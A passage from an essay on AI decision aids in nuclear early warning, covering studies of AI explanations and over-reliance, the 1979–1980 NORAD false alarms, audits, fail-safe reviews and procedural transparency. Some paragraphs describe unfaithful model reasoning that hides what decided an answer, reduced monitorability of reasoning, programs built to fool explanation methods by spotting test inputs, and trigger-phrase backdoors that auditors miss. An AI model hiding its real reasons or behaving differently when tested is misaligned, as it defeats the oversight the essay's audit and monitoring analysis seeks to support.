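| Assessments disagreed: people rejected wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. People therefore couldn't tell from agreement whether the advice was right, but seeing agreement made them follow the advice more and catch fewer of its errors. Seeing disagreement made almost no difference.

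This complicates the earlier advice to show crews a separate assessment for each type of sensor. Agreement between independent sensors is strong evidence, and a crew should respond to it. But both assessments of the cars came from the same language model and could share its mistakes, and a crew can't tell from two matching lines on a screen whether their sources are independent. A display that shows agreement should therefore also state what software and data the sources share. It should also explain what disagreement means. Nobody told the car buyers this, and they couldn't learn it from experience because they never found out whether their answers were right.

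Half of the participants also read written reasons for the advice. Their decisions were about three percentage points more accurate, but only because they followed the aid more often and it was right more often than they were. They were no better at catching errors. Someone who followed the aid every time would have scored 75%, while the best of the four groups averaged 66.9%. In nuclear warning, where nearly all alarms are false, following the machine more often would make decisions worse.

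Persuasive writing doesn't seem to help either. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the US Army Research Laboratory, 320 people predicted whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned above a certain income. Some saw only a language model's prediction, while others also read a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People followed the model's prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than with none, and much of the increase seemed to come from cases where the model was wrong. The extremely persuasive explanations slowed decisions, even though timing began only after the whole text had appeared.

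Explanations can also raise confidence without improving answers. In a difficult task described in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 37.0% right unaided, 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation. Their confidence rose significantly when they saw the explanation. The published statistics imply that only about 27 people took part, so the result needs to be replicated.

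The effect of an AI's explanation depends on the user's expertise. Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians on diagnosing skin diseases. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that, for the public, a written explanation improved accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right, more than the AI's answer alone did. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1% with the explanation and by 14.6% without it. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* attributes the non-experts' gains largely to deference to the AI.

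The physicians resisted wrong advice better. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with written explanations and by 25.8% with the answer alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The explanations did make their confidence better reflect whether they were right, which would be valuable in an officer reporting to a president.

### When an explanation helps someone catch an error

Older experiments suggest why the results vary. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on tasks such as judging whether reviews were positive and answering law-school entrance questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported five studies in which 731 participants solved mazes with an AI's help. When the maze was hard, people accepted fewer wrong answers if the explanation showed the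 route. Checking a marked route for walls is much easier than solving a hard maze.

An explanation is most useful to an officer if checking it takes less work than making the assessment herself. A satellite image with the suspicious bright spots marked may meet this condition. A paragraph about why the software rated an attack as likely usually won't, because she would have to make the assessment herself to find out whether the paragraph is right.

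Visible flaws in an explanation's reasoning also help people reject wrong answers. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on wrong answers in particular. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, a study of radiology reports, describes cases where the person and the AI were both wrong at first, but the person moved to the right answer after seeing the explanation for the AI's prediction.

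People may also need to learn which explanations to believe. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) suggests that explanations may help people learn a task by drawing attention to the features that matter, especially when people must work out which cases to leave to the AI. Marusich and colleagues found that explanations brought no gain in accuracy, even though participants were told after every answer whether it was right. But their participants had 26 cases to learn from, including practice, while a warning crew sees thousands of tracks a month.

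### A stated reason may not be the real one

An explanation is faithful if the reason it gives is what actually produced the output, even if that reason is foolish. An unfaithful explanation can still give an excellent reason that had nothing to do with the result.

One way to test an explanation is to change the factor it cites and see whether the software's answer changes. If a display gives a source's speed as the reason for an alert, but the software gives the same answer at a quite different speed, the explanation is probably unfaithful. Developers can run thousands of these tests before a system enters service, but an officer can't run any during an alert.

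Feature-attribution methods have a mixed record. Mishra and colleagues note that different methods often give contradictory accounts of the same output from the same model, so at least one of those accounts must be wrong. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested methods that highlight the parts of an image a neural network supposedly used. When they replaced the network's learned settings with random numbers, some methods still highlighted nearly the same parts of the image, so their results can't have depended much on what the network had learned. Other methods passed the test.

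People can also fool these methods on purpose. SHAP and a similar method called LIME work by feeding a program artificial inputs. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built programs that made biased decisions about real people but switched to a harmless rule when an input looked artificial. The explanations often pointed to the harmless rule. A supplier who wanted to hide a defect in warning software could try the same trick.

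Language models can write out their reasoning before answering, which looks more like an explanation than a list of numbers does. But the text may leave out what decided the answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the correct option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and their written reasoning supported those answers without mentioning the pattern. Anthropic reported in 2025 that when its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint included in a question, the written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

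Newer models are not necessarily better in this respect. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that its newest model's reasoning had become less monitorable, meaning that an observer reading what the model writes is less able to detect what it is doing, including misbehaviour. A company has little reason to invent bad news about its own product.

In *Trust but Verify*, a US Air Force paper on language models as advisers, Perry (2026) wants commanders to be able to "override, audit, and understand" a model's output. When a model's stated reasoning doesn't reflect the real basis for its advice, it mainly damages the commander's understanding. She can still overrule the advice, but she will find it harder to judge when she should.

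### Using a model simple enough to read

The other way to get a faithful explanation is to use a model that shows exactly how it reached its answer, such as a short list of rules or a points system. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use such models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. She disputes the common belief that such models must be less accurate, at least where the data consist of meaningful, well-organised features. One of her examples is a short list of rules that uses age, sex and criminal record to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a secret commercial formula used in American courts.

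Her argument applies fairly well to the Space Force's filter for false missile tracks, which compares features such as motion, speed and altitude. It applies less well to raw infrared images, since nobody can write a short rule about thousands of pixels, and neural networks have a large advantage there.

How much accuracy to give up for a readable model depends on which errors increase. Suppose a neural network removes 80% of the false tracks and a readable model removes 70%, and neither discards a real launch. With about 6,500 tracks a month, nearly all of them false, the readable model leaves roughly 650 more for people to examine, or about 22 a day. The extra work may be worthwhile because an engineer can search the readable model's rules for mistakes. But the readable model would be the worse choice if it discarded even a few more real launches than the neural network.

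Readable models help engineers more than they help operators. Mishra and colleagues cite work by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who found that showing people how a model reached its prediction could make them less likely to notice large errors, because they attended to the model instead of the case. An officer with two minutes should probably look at the satellite image instead of the model's rules, though an engineer with a month to read those rules might notice that none of them accounts for the sun.

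A compromise is to have a neural network judge a few things that people understand, such as whether there is high cloud or whether a source is accelerating, and to combine those judgments into a score with a simple rule. An officer who knows the network has missed high cloud can correct that judgment and see the score change. Mishra and colleagues describe research on this type of model in which merely showing people the intermediate judgments made them agree with the model more but did not make them more accurate. Being able to correct the judgments seems to matter more than being able to see them.

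### False confidence, and displays that invite disagreement

Some of this evidence supports an objection to explaining nuclear assessments at all. If explanations mostly persuade, a president who hears a fluent argument for believing an alarm may be worse off than one who hears only that a satellite has reported something. A persuasive explanation can lead people to trust wrong advice, an effect that *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls the "white box paradox".

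*AI In The Line Of Fire*, an article on nuclear targeting, opens with a fictional machine that recommends a demonstration strike with a tactical nuclear weapon and gives it "73.7% projected deterrence effectiveness" and an escalation risk of 14.2%. No state has ever carried out such a strike during a crisis, so nobody could have calibrated these figures, and the decimal places make a guess look like a measurement. The article favours transparency and training in what it calls healthy scepticism.

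The danger is probably greatest at the top of the chain of command. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that the skin-disease explanations were much less persuasive to people with clinical training, though they still had some effect. A warning officer is more like the physicians in that study and a head of state more like the members of the public, so they should not get the same explanation. An officer can use the image, the fault conditions and the state of each sensor. A head of state needs to hear what remains unconfirmed and when confirmation could arrive, preferably from someone who has checked.

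Reading also takes time. At 240 words a minute, an explanation of 120 words uses up a quarter of an officer's two minutes.

But removing explanations would leave only the bare verdict, and in 1983 that was a false report of a launch, given with the highest confidence. Supporters of explanation can reply that the experiments mostly tested displays that gave reasons for accepting the machine's answer, and that designers could build displays that help people question it. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this idea on 199 people choosing ingredients to make meals healthier. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. They accepted wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice and an explanation straight away, but they tended to dislike the designs that worked best. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks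 of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* also reports that people relied on the AI more when they saw its explanation before forming their own view.

A warning display could show the best innocent explanation of an alert beside the alarming one, along with a check that could tell them apart. For the 1983 alarm, the innocent explanation would be sunlight reflecting off clouds, and the check would be to view the same area from another angle. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing separate assessments only when they conflict, so that people aren't swayed by agreement between them. In a warning centre this would work only briefly, because crews would soon learn that the absence of a message meant the assessments agreed.

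People who are invited to disagree may disagree with everything. Mishra and colleagues cite a study in which a dissenting second opinion made people rely less on an AI whether or not the AI was right. A display that always offered an innocent explanation would also offer one during a real attack, and a language model asked to write that explanation could make it very convincing.

None of these experiments tested a nuclear warning display. A command could test one in a simulator by giving different crews the same alerts in different formats. If crews accepted 20% of false alarms with one display and 10% with another, the test would need about 200 false alarms per display to have a good chance of detecting the difference. As with the North Korea experiment, it would also need simulated attacks, or crews could pass by rejecting every alert.

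## Having the system audited by people who did not build it

An officer has minutes to question an alert, but an auditor can spend months examining the system that produced it. Auditors don't share all the builders' assumptions, so they may look for faults the builders never considered. The United States saw both the value and the limits of such audits after its warning computers falsely reported Soviet attacks in November 1979 and June 1980.

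### What happened in 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's headquarters under Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado showed a Soviet attack with 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him on board.

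The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* recounts that the warning centre contacted its radar sites, which detected no attack. Tensions with Moscow were low, so some people had doubted the alarm from the start. According to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, satellite data had not confirmed an attack after six minutes.

NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live warning display. The usual explanation, that someone loaded a training tape by mistake, came from Pentagon briefings, and the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls it a distortion. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the head of the Air Force that a board of inquiry had spent four months on the incident without reproducing the failure. He left open whether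 a person, a computer or both had caused it.

Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the alarms of the following June. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes how the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, and more 18 seconds later. Staff there called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

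Within minutes all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different posts were seeing different attacks. The posts could check what the sensors had detected because the satellites and one type of radar sent data straight to each post, as well as through NORAD's computers.

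The Pentagon's duty officer then called a conference of more senior people, mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. This triggered the usual precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed there was no threat.

NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. The fault recurred on 6 June, which allowed NORAD to find it, but the bomber crews had to start their engines again.

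Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent chip in the equipment that packaged NORAD's results into messages. To check that its lines were working, NORAD continuously sent the other posts messages in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip turned some of the zeros into twos, and nobody at NORAD could see the outgoing messages. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter, however, that NORAD could not get the suspected chip to fail again in tests.

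### What the inquiries changed

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published its own report, *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, in May 1981. The table combines the main changes described in that report and the senators' report.

| Weakness | Change |
|---|---|
| NORAD tested software on its live warning computers | A separate test centre, at a cost of $16 million |
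| Line checks used the format of an attack warning | Line checks use an ordinary test message |
| Nothing compared outgoing messages with the original data | Programs trace each message, and a display shows NORAD what it is sending |
| Strategic Air Command alerted its bombers at any sign of attack | In most conditions, the duty officer first compares NORAD's data with data direct from the sensors |

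NORAD also added a cyclic redundancy check. The sender treats the message as one long number, divides it by an agreed number and attaches the remainder. The receiver repeats the division and rejects the message if the remainders differ. This catches a chip that alters digits after the sender has done the division, but not an error that was already in the message, so the test data of November 1979 would have passed the check.

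The two inquiries described the danger differently. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the country had "in no way" been close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly at every stage. GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both may be right, since bomber crews can react too early without anyone ordering a nuclear strike. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev was worried enough about the 1979 alarm to write to Carter.

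Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the crews could have coped with a real attack that began with stray data. They had seen "an air of confusion" after everyone agreed that the June data were false. No one could tell from these incidents, because every alarm was false.

### The steps of an audit

An audit of a warning system has roughly seven steps. Secrecy complicates all of them, and any of them can become a formality.

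1. Fix the claim and the criteria. No finding could refute "the system is safe" until someone says what that means. "No single failed part can make missiles appear on another post's screen" is a better claim, and NORAD's system would have failed it in June 1980. Nuclear criteria may have to stay secret because they tell an enemy what he must defeat, so someone outside the programme should hold a dated copy before work begins. If the criteria change once the results are in, the audit was only formal.

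2. Obtain access. Auditors need security clearances, sometimes from the organisation they are examining. They should choose their own samples and record every request that someone refuses. GAO was open about the limits of its 1981 review: it had little time, worked mainly at NORAD's headquarters and relied on NORAD's own analyses to judge its interim upgrades. If the programme office picks everything the auditors see, they have attended a briefing.

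3. Examine the data, the design, the tests and the way people use the system. Auditors can check that developers kept test recordings out of the training data, rerun some of the tests and sit with a crew through a night shift. They should also follow one alert from the sensor to the last screen. In June 1980 NORAD's analysis was correct but the messages were wrong, so an auditor who stopped at the analysis would have found nothing. Secrecy rules may clear each auditor for only part of that path, and at least one needs to see all of it. An audit that covers only documents is a formality. One contractor's preliminary findings in 1980 praised NORAD's test-control procedures as apparently excellent, less than a year after simulated missiles had reached the live screens. The procedures may have improved by then, but somebody would have had to watch people following them to find out.

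4. Try to make the system fail. Auditors can cut a data feed, replay old data as new or alter single digits. They should do this on a separate copy, as the events of 6 June showed. A method that works is a dangerous secret, so few people should learn it, but those few must include the engineers who will repair the fault. If the developers chose the attacks, surviving them means little.

5. Report. Hart and Goldwater wrote both a classified version and a public one. The classified report should go to someone who can act on it and has no stake in the programme. A public version can usually give at least the verdict, the number of serious faults and how many remain. An audit is a formality if the office under examination can delete findings.

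6. Require correction. Each fault needs a deadline and a person responsible for it, and the auditors need the power to delay the system's entry into service. In 1977 an Air Force review group recommended a single manager for all the contracts on NORAD's new computers, and the division that ran many of them refused. GAO made its own recommendations in 1978. According to GAO, the Air Force took no effective action and accepted the deficient system in September 1979, two months before the first alarm. Outsiders can't see whether anyone has repaired a secret fault, so the auditors have to come back and check.

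7. Repeat the audit after changes. An approval needs an expiry date, just as a test statement does. Members of a secret review usually can't take their notes with them, which means that somebody has to store their test cases for the next team. Follow-up after 1980 was poor. By 1985 false reports had not stopped, and GAO found no evidence that anyone was submitting the quarterly progress reports Congress had recommended.

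Following GAO's advice probably would not have prevented the alarms. According to GAO's 1981 summary, its earlier reports had asked for central management, new computers, a better power supply and freedom from having to use the military's standard equipment. None of these changes would clearly have kept a simulation off the live screens or put a check on outgoing messages. GAO had reported on NORAD twice before the first alarm and once more before June 1980, apparently without noticing either weakness.

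### Certification and surety reviews

Nuclear weapons themselves already go through demanding checks. The US Defense Department has four standards for "surety", its word for the safety, security and control of these weapons. The standards require measures to prevent a nuclear explosion in an accident, to prevent deliberate arming or launch without a proper order, to prevent unintended arming or launch, and to keep the weapons secure. American designers must also keep the chance of an unintended nuclear explosion below one in a billion over a weapon's life in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident.

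Nobody could confirm such figures by testing, so designers rely on physics. A "strong link" blocks electricity from the detonators until it receives a particular signal. A "weak link" elsewhere in the firing circuit permanently fails at a temperature the strong link can still survive. In a fire, the weapon should therefore become unable to fire before the strong link fails. An auditor can heat the parts and see which fails first.

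In safety design certification, the Air Force checks equipment against safety requirements before using it with nuclear weapons. For the most critical software, a team independent of the developer also searches for ways the code could contribute to arming or launching a weapon improperly. In a surety review, a group with members from several organisations studies the whole weapon system before it enters service and periodically afterwards, and recommends safety rules for its crews.

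These checks focus on the weapon, but a false warning could lead to nuclear war without violating any of the four standards. If a president believed the warning and ordered a launch, the order would be proper and the missiles would work as designed. An audit of the warning system must therefore be broader than weapons certification.

A neural network also has no obvious equivalent of a weak link. Engineers can put one around the network, for example by making the display revert to raw sensor data whenever the network stops responding, but this does not help when the network keeps running and gives wrong answers.

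### Fail-safe reviews

Fail-safe reviews cover command and warning. In *Guarding the unthinkable*, Berghofer (2025) finds one of the first nuclear uses of "fail safe" in a 1958 Air Force memorandum. The term meant that bombers could take off on an alarm but would continue to their targets only if they received a specific order. If communications failed, they would turn back.

The United States is the only nuclear state known to have carried out comprehensive reviews of this kind, and Berghofer counts two. An independent commission carried out the first between 1990 and 1992. It had to judge whether the command system could both prevent unauthorised use and promptly carry out a genuine order, aims that can easily conflict. At least one recommendation led to a change visible to outsiders when the Navy added coded control devices to its Trident missiles in the late 1990s.

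Congress ordered the second review in the defence authorisation act for 2022 because of new threats in space, cyberspace and information warfare. The act required the defence secretary to charter an independent study of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons and related systems, according to the European Leadership Network's *global nuclear fail safe meeting summaries and related documents*. The study ended in 2024. Berghofer assumed in October 2025 that Congress had not yet heard the results, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* states that it had. The Initiative is probably better informed, because it worked with Congress to set up the review. Still, it's striking that the two organisations' accounts differ, since they work together on fail-safe reviews.

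In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2026), Isabelle Williams argues that fail-safe reviews should cover AI. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems mostly behave as designed, that human judgment is central to decisions and that engineers can test a technology adequately. She thinks AI may undermine all three assumptions. Like Shanahan, she sees AI spreading well beyond the command system, so reviewers would first have to find out where it is.

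Her first assumption was never very safe, since the chip of 1980 didn't behave as designed either. The difference is that engineers could trace that error to a part and replace it. Her point about testing is stronger, because a language model's advice can change so much with the wording or language of a question. The Nuclear Threat Initiative campaigns for fail-safe reviews, so it isn't a neutral judge of how urgent they are, but her argument for finding out where the AI is doesn't depend on its neutrality.

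Such a review would also need criteria, and there may not be any. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (June 2025) describes a workshop held the previous February for 30 people from government, universities and think tanks. The participants knew of no process or metrics for assessing proposals to add AI to NC3. The workshop was unclassified, so a secret process could exist, but some participants worked in government and might have been expected to know of one.

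The participants agreed on a rough ranking of their concerns. They were least worried about uses with low stakes, real data and human oversight, such as maintenance, and more worried about planning, targeting and advice on decisions. They also put early warning among the low-stakes uses, at least where rule-based software combines the data. That is hard to accept because conventional software sent false attack warnings to several command posts in 1979 and 1980.

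The Federation also recommends comparing each proposal with ways of getting the same benefit without AI. If a new tool is meant to give a president four more minutes, for example, an auditor should ask whether a change of doctrine could provide that time more safely. Developers are unlikely to ask this themselves, because the answer might show that their product is unnecessary.

### A safety case for a warning aid

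One way to state what an auditor should check is a safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence to the claim that a system is safe for a particular use. Britain requires safety cases for nuclear power stations and offshore oil platforms. Here is one for an invented aid that dims doubtful missile tracks on a crew's screen, with invented results:

- Main claim: A crew using the aid is no more likely to miss a single missile launch than a crew without it.
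- Supporting claim A: The aid never removes a track. Evidence: a formal proof about the short program that controls the display.
- Supporting claim B: Crews notice a real launch even when the aid has dimmed it. Evidence: in a simulator, crews noticed 598 of 600 dimmed launches and 597 of 600 at normal brightness.
- Supporting claim C: If the aid fails, all tracks return to normal brightness. Evidence: auditors made it crash 300 times, and the tracks returned each time.
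- Limits: The case covers version 7, with at most 200 tracks on the screen. It does not cover a large attack.

The layout makes it easier to see that claim A depends on claim B, since showing a launch on the screen is no use if the crew overlooks it. An auditor would probably test claim B first by repeating the trial at the end of a night shift, with crews who had used the aid for months and had stopped looking at dim tracks. Claim C also has a gap, because the aid might freeze instead of crashing and leave an old picture on the screen. The developers would have to add evidence about freezing or weaken the claim.

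A well-presented safety case can also be badly reasoned. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and that the independent adviser had approved their work without checking it properly. A command could reduce this risk by paying auditors to write a case that the system is dangerous, then making the developers answer it.

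### Who counts as independent

After the June 1980 failures, Honeywell audited its own equipment at NORAD to confirm that it was correctly configured. The check was useful, but Honeywell had an interest in the result. Ford Aerospace, which had helped to write the communications software, analysed the failures with NORAD's engineers and blamed the chip. GAO, which had no contract to protect, blamed insufficient software checks on outgoing messages. Both explanations were true, but GAO's was more useful because a bad chip should not have been able to trigger a false warning of nuclear attack. The political scientist Scott Sagan has criticised defence officials for blaming cheap chips and individual mistakes instead of their own organisation.

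It also matters who asks for an audit. Hart and Goldwater wanted to exempt warning computers from federal purchasing rules, which they thought guaranteed delays and obsolete equipment. GAO found no evidence that the rules had caused NORAD's problems. A reader might well be suspicious of that finding, because the rules came from the Brooks Act and Jack Brooks was the chairman who had asked GAO to investigate. But GAO published a timetable that readers can judge without trusting Brooks or GAO very much. It showed that buying the computers took the normal 34 months, while getting them into service would take about ten years instead of the usual two and a half.

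Few people can audit nuclear systems, because so much about them is secret. Those who understand warning systems and have the right clearances have often helped to run them, and may hope for more work from the same command. Berghofer calls the American fail-safe reviewers "semi-independent", because they had access to secrets but did not belong to the nuclear enterprise. Complete outsiders would be more independent but easier to mislead.

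A mixed audit team is probably the best option, and AI makes it more necessary. Williams points out that people who build advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI. A legislature could choose some of the members and give them fixed terms, so that the command could not dismiss them for reporting bad news. Even so, experts who trained in the same places may all overlook the same fault.

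### Commercial models

A company that sells a language model to the military may refuse to disclose its training data, its internal settings or its own safety tests. Auditors can then only ask the model questions and study the answers. If someone has trained the model to behave differently when a particular phrase appears, auditors who don't know the phrase could ask a million questions without triggering that behavior.

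Access to the settings would help auditors only to a degree, because nobody can yet read a large neural network the way an engineer reads a wiring diagram. The training data would let them look for planted documents and for test questions the model had already seen.

A buyer can at least insist on a fixed copy of the model that runs on government computers, so that the company can't change it after the audit. If the company still withholds the training data, the auditors should write "not examined" beside every claim that depends on it. The command would then have to give the model a less dangerous job or find another supplier.

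*Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief by a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, argues for accrediting models for specific uses instead of declaring them safe for government in general. This suits nuclear work well, because an audit of how a model summarises maintenance records doesn't test whether it can judge an enemy's intentions. If the model had a general certificate, people would be more likely to use it for both.

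### Trusting an audit one cannot read

The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* recommends independent audits of AI in nuclear operations. Most citizens will never see such an audit, and many officers who rely on an audited system won't have clearance for the full report, so one might ask how the audits would help them.

An audit result of "pass", with no further detail, is evidence that a system is good if a bad system would probably have failed. Suppose someone thinks a system is equally likely to be good or bad, and the auditors pass 95% of good systems. If they also pass 80% of bad ones, a pass should raise her confidence that the system is good only from 50% to 54%. If they pass 20% of bad ones, it should raise her confidence to 83%. She needs some idea of how strict the auditors are, but she doesn't need to understand the system herself.

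Auditors' past decisions help show whether their approval can be trusted. Auditors who have never failed a system are more likely to be lenient than to have examined only excellent systems. GAO has repeatedly criticized NORAD, which gives people some reason to believe it when it approves, as it did of NORAD's plans for new computers in 1981. Rejections of expensive or prestigious systems should count for more, because an agency could try to look strict by failing systems that nobody cares about.

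Citizens can also rely on representatives with security clearances to read the audit for them, especially if those representatives have reason to disagree. Hart was a Democrat, and Goldwater was a Republican who had run for president on a platform of military strength. Their joint conclusion that the crews had prevented any irrevocable reaction is more persuasive than the same statement from the Air Force, though both men sat on the committee that oversees the armed forces and may have shared its sympathy for them.

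Changes that cost money are harder to fake than statements. The coded devices on Trident missiles suggest that the reviewers of 1990 to 1992 found a real weakness and that somebody acted on it. As of October 2025, Berghofer knew of no public statement from the Trump administration about how it would implement the second review's findings. Until a comparable change becomes visible, the second review alone gives outsiders little reason to trust the system more.

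## Making the procedure visible to commanders, the public and rival states

A change such as the coded devices on Trident missiles may take years to become visible to outsiders. A state can show people much sooner how it would reach a nuclear decision, without publishing its code or sensor data. Making visible the rules, roles and records by which people reach a decision is called procedural transparency. In criminal courts, for example, anyone can find out how many jurors must agree and who may appeal, although the jury's discussion stays secret.

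### What can be open and what can stay secret

The table shows how a warning centre might divide each element of its procedure.

| Element | What the public could know | What could stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Rules fixed in advance | An alert needs two types of sensor | The exact thresholds |
| Named roles | Which post assesses and which advises | Who is on duty, and where |
| Two-person authorisation | Which steps need two people | Codes and keys |
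| Right to object | Who may object, and to whom | What they objected to |
| Tamper-evident records | A daily code that would expose later changes | The records |
| Review afterwards | How many false alarms, and what changed | Technical causes |

Rules fixed in advance stop people from lowering the standard of evidence when they are frightened. The rules should include their exceptions, such as the one that lets an American site commander, during a crisis, drop a safeguard against accidental missile reports.

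A commander should know nearly everything in the table, and also which parts of a briefing came from software. Shanahan worries that a leader may not know AI played a part. A simple remedy is for the procedure to name one officer who must tell the leader when it did.

Two-person authorisation is normal in American launch centres, where two officers have to act together to fire a missile, but the president needs nobody's consent to order a launch. A second person also adds less protection if both read the same display. Two people who each independently notice 90% of false alarms will together miss only 1%, but they may miss 10% if both rely on the same software.

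Officers need to be able to use a right to object without being punished for it. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch Minuteman missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. Petrov's superiors also reprimanded him, though the official reason was paperwork. An officer who knows these stories may keep quiet even if the rules allow objections.

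Objections from warning officers do less harm to deterrence than objections from launch crews. A crew that may refuse a proper order makes retaliation a little less certain, whereas a warning officer who disagrees with the software only gives the president more information. The procedure could let the officer attach one line of dissent to an alert and require the president's briefer to read it out.

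Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, describe three phases of accountability taken from Thomas Schillemans. If these phases were applied to a false alarm, the crew would first give an account of what it did. Reviewers would then question that account and finally reach a judgment, which might mean a sanction or a change to the procedure. The crew can only give a useful account if somebody decided beforehand what to record.

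Reviews have a drawback, because people who expect to justify themselves tend to take fewer risks and pay more attention to things that don't matter. This caution could be dangerous in a warning centre, where an officer might feel safer passing on a doubtful alarm than explaining later why she stopped it. Reviewers should judge her by what she knew at the time, and treat a needless warning as a mistake too.

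### Does a fair procedure make people accept a decision?

Cranefield and Oren cite research suggesting that accountability can raise trust in an organisation, partly by signalling competence. Procedural-justice researchers study the narrower question of whether people accept decisions more readily when the procedure seems fair, even if they dislike the result.

In an experiment published in 1990, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave students a task and a target to meet. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, when it could no longer change, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did.

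Experiments on whether transparency makes people trust algorithms have given mixed results. In 2016 René Kizilcec studied 103 students on an online course, where an algorithm adjusted the grades that students gave one another. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they received an explanation of how the adjustment worked. Showing them the raw grades as well removed the benefit. Explanations made no difference to students who got roughly the grade they expected.

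In 2019 Min Kyung Lee and colleagues asked small groups to divide goods with an algorithm's help. Telling people which standards of fairness the algorithm followed did not, on its own, make the result seem fairer, and explaining the result sometimes made it seem less fair. Letting the group change the result did make it seem fairer. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey also found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

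Peter Esaiasson and colleagues found, in a large set of experiments on public decisions also published in 2019, that fair procedure had some effect on whether people accepted a decision, but liking the outcome mattered far more.

This evidence applies only partly to nuclear command. It suggests that officers will accept a decision aid more readily if they can overrule it, and perhaps if they had a say in its rules. It may also apply to the public when a government is choosing a warning system, since voters can argue about that choice and reverse it. But nobody can appeal against a nuclear launch, and a good procedure would do little to reconcile people to the result.

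The experiments are even less relevant to rival states. One leading explanation for the effect is that fair treatment shows people that their own group respects them, and China is not part of America's group. China wants to know whether American software will mistake a Chinese missile test for an attack.

Acceptance can also be the wrong goal. The students who spoke too late to influence their target still had a higher opinion of the procedure. A command could likewise raise trust in a useless warning system by consulting its officers and then ignoring their advice. Openness makes trust more warranted only if what people can see would let them detect a failure.

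### Proving that someone followed a secret rule

People can check a published rule against the decisions it produces, but some rules stop working once everybody knows them. A tax office that published its rule for choosing which returns to audit would help cheats avoid being chosen, but taxpayers still want to know that the office isn't singling out its critics.

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) offers a way to meet both demands. The aim is what a 2016 blog post on the work, *accountable algorithms*, calls "procedural regularity", meaning that officials fix a rule in advance and apply it consistently in all cases. The post argues that partial transparency is often enough for this, because computer scientists can link what officials disclose to what they keep secret so that outsiders can check one against the other.

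The method uses two cryptographic tools. A commitment, like a sealed envelope, fixes a text without revealing it. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Suppose warning software gives each event a satellite score and a radar score, both whole numbers from 0 to 100. Its secret rule is to alert the leadership if the satellite score is at least 70 and the radar score is at least 60.

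1. Commit to the rule. A hash function, H, turns any text into a short string of digits. In practice, nobody can work back from the string to the text or find two texts that give the same string. The centre chooses a long random number r, keeps it secret and publishes

   c = H(70, 60, r)

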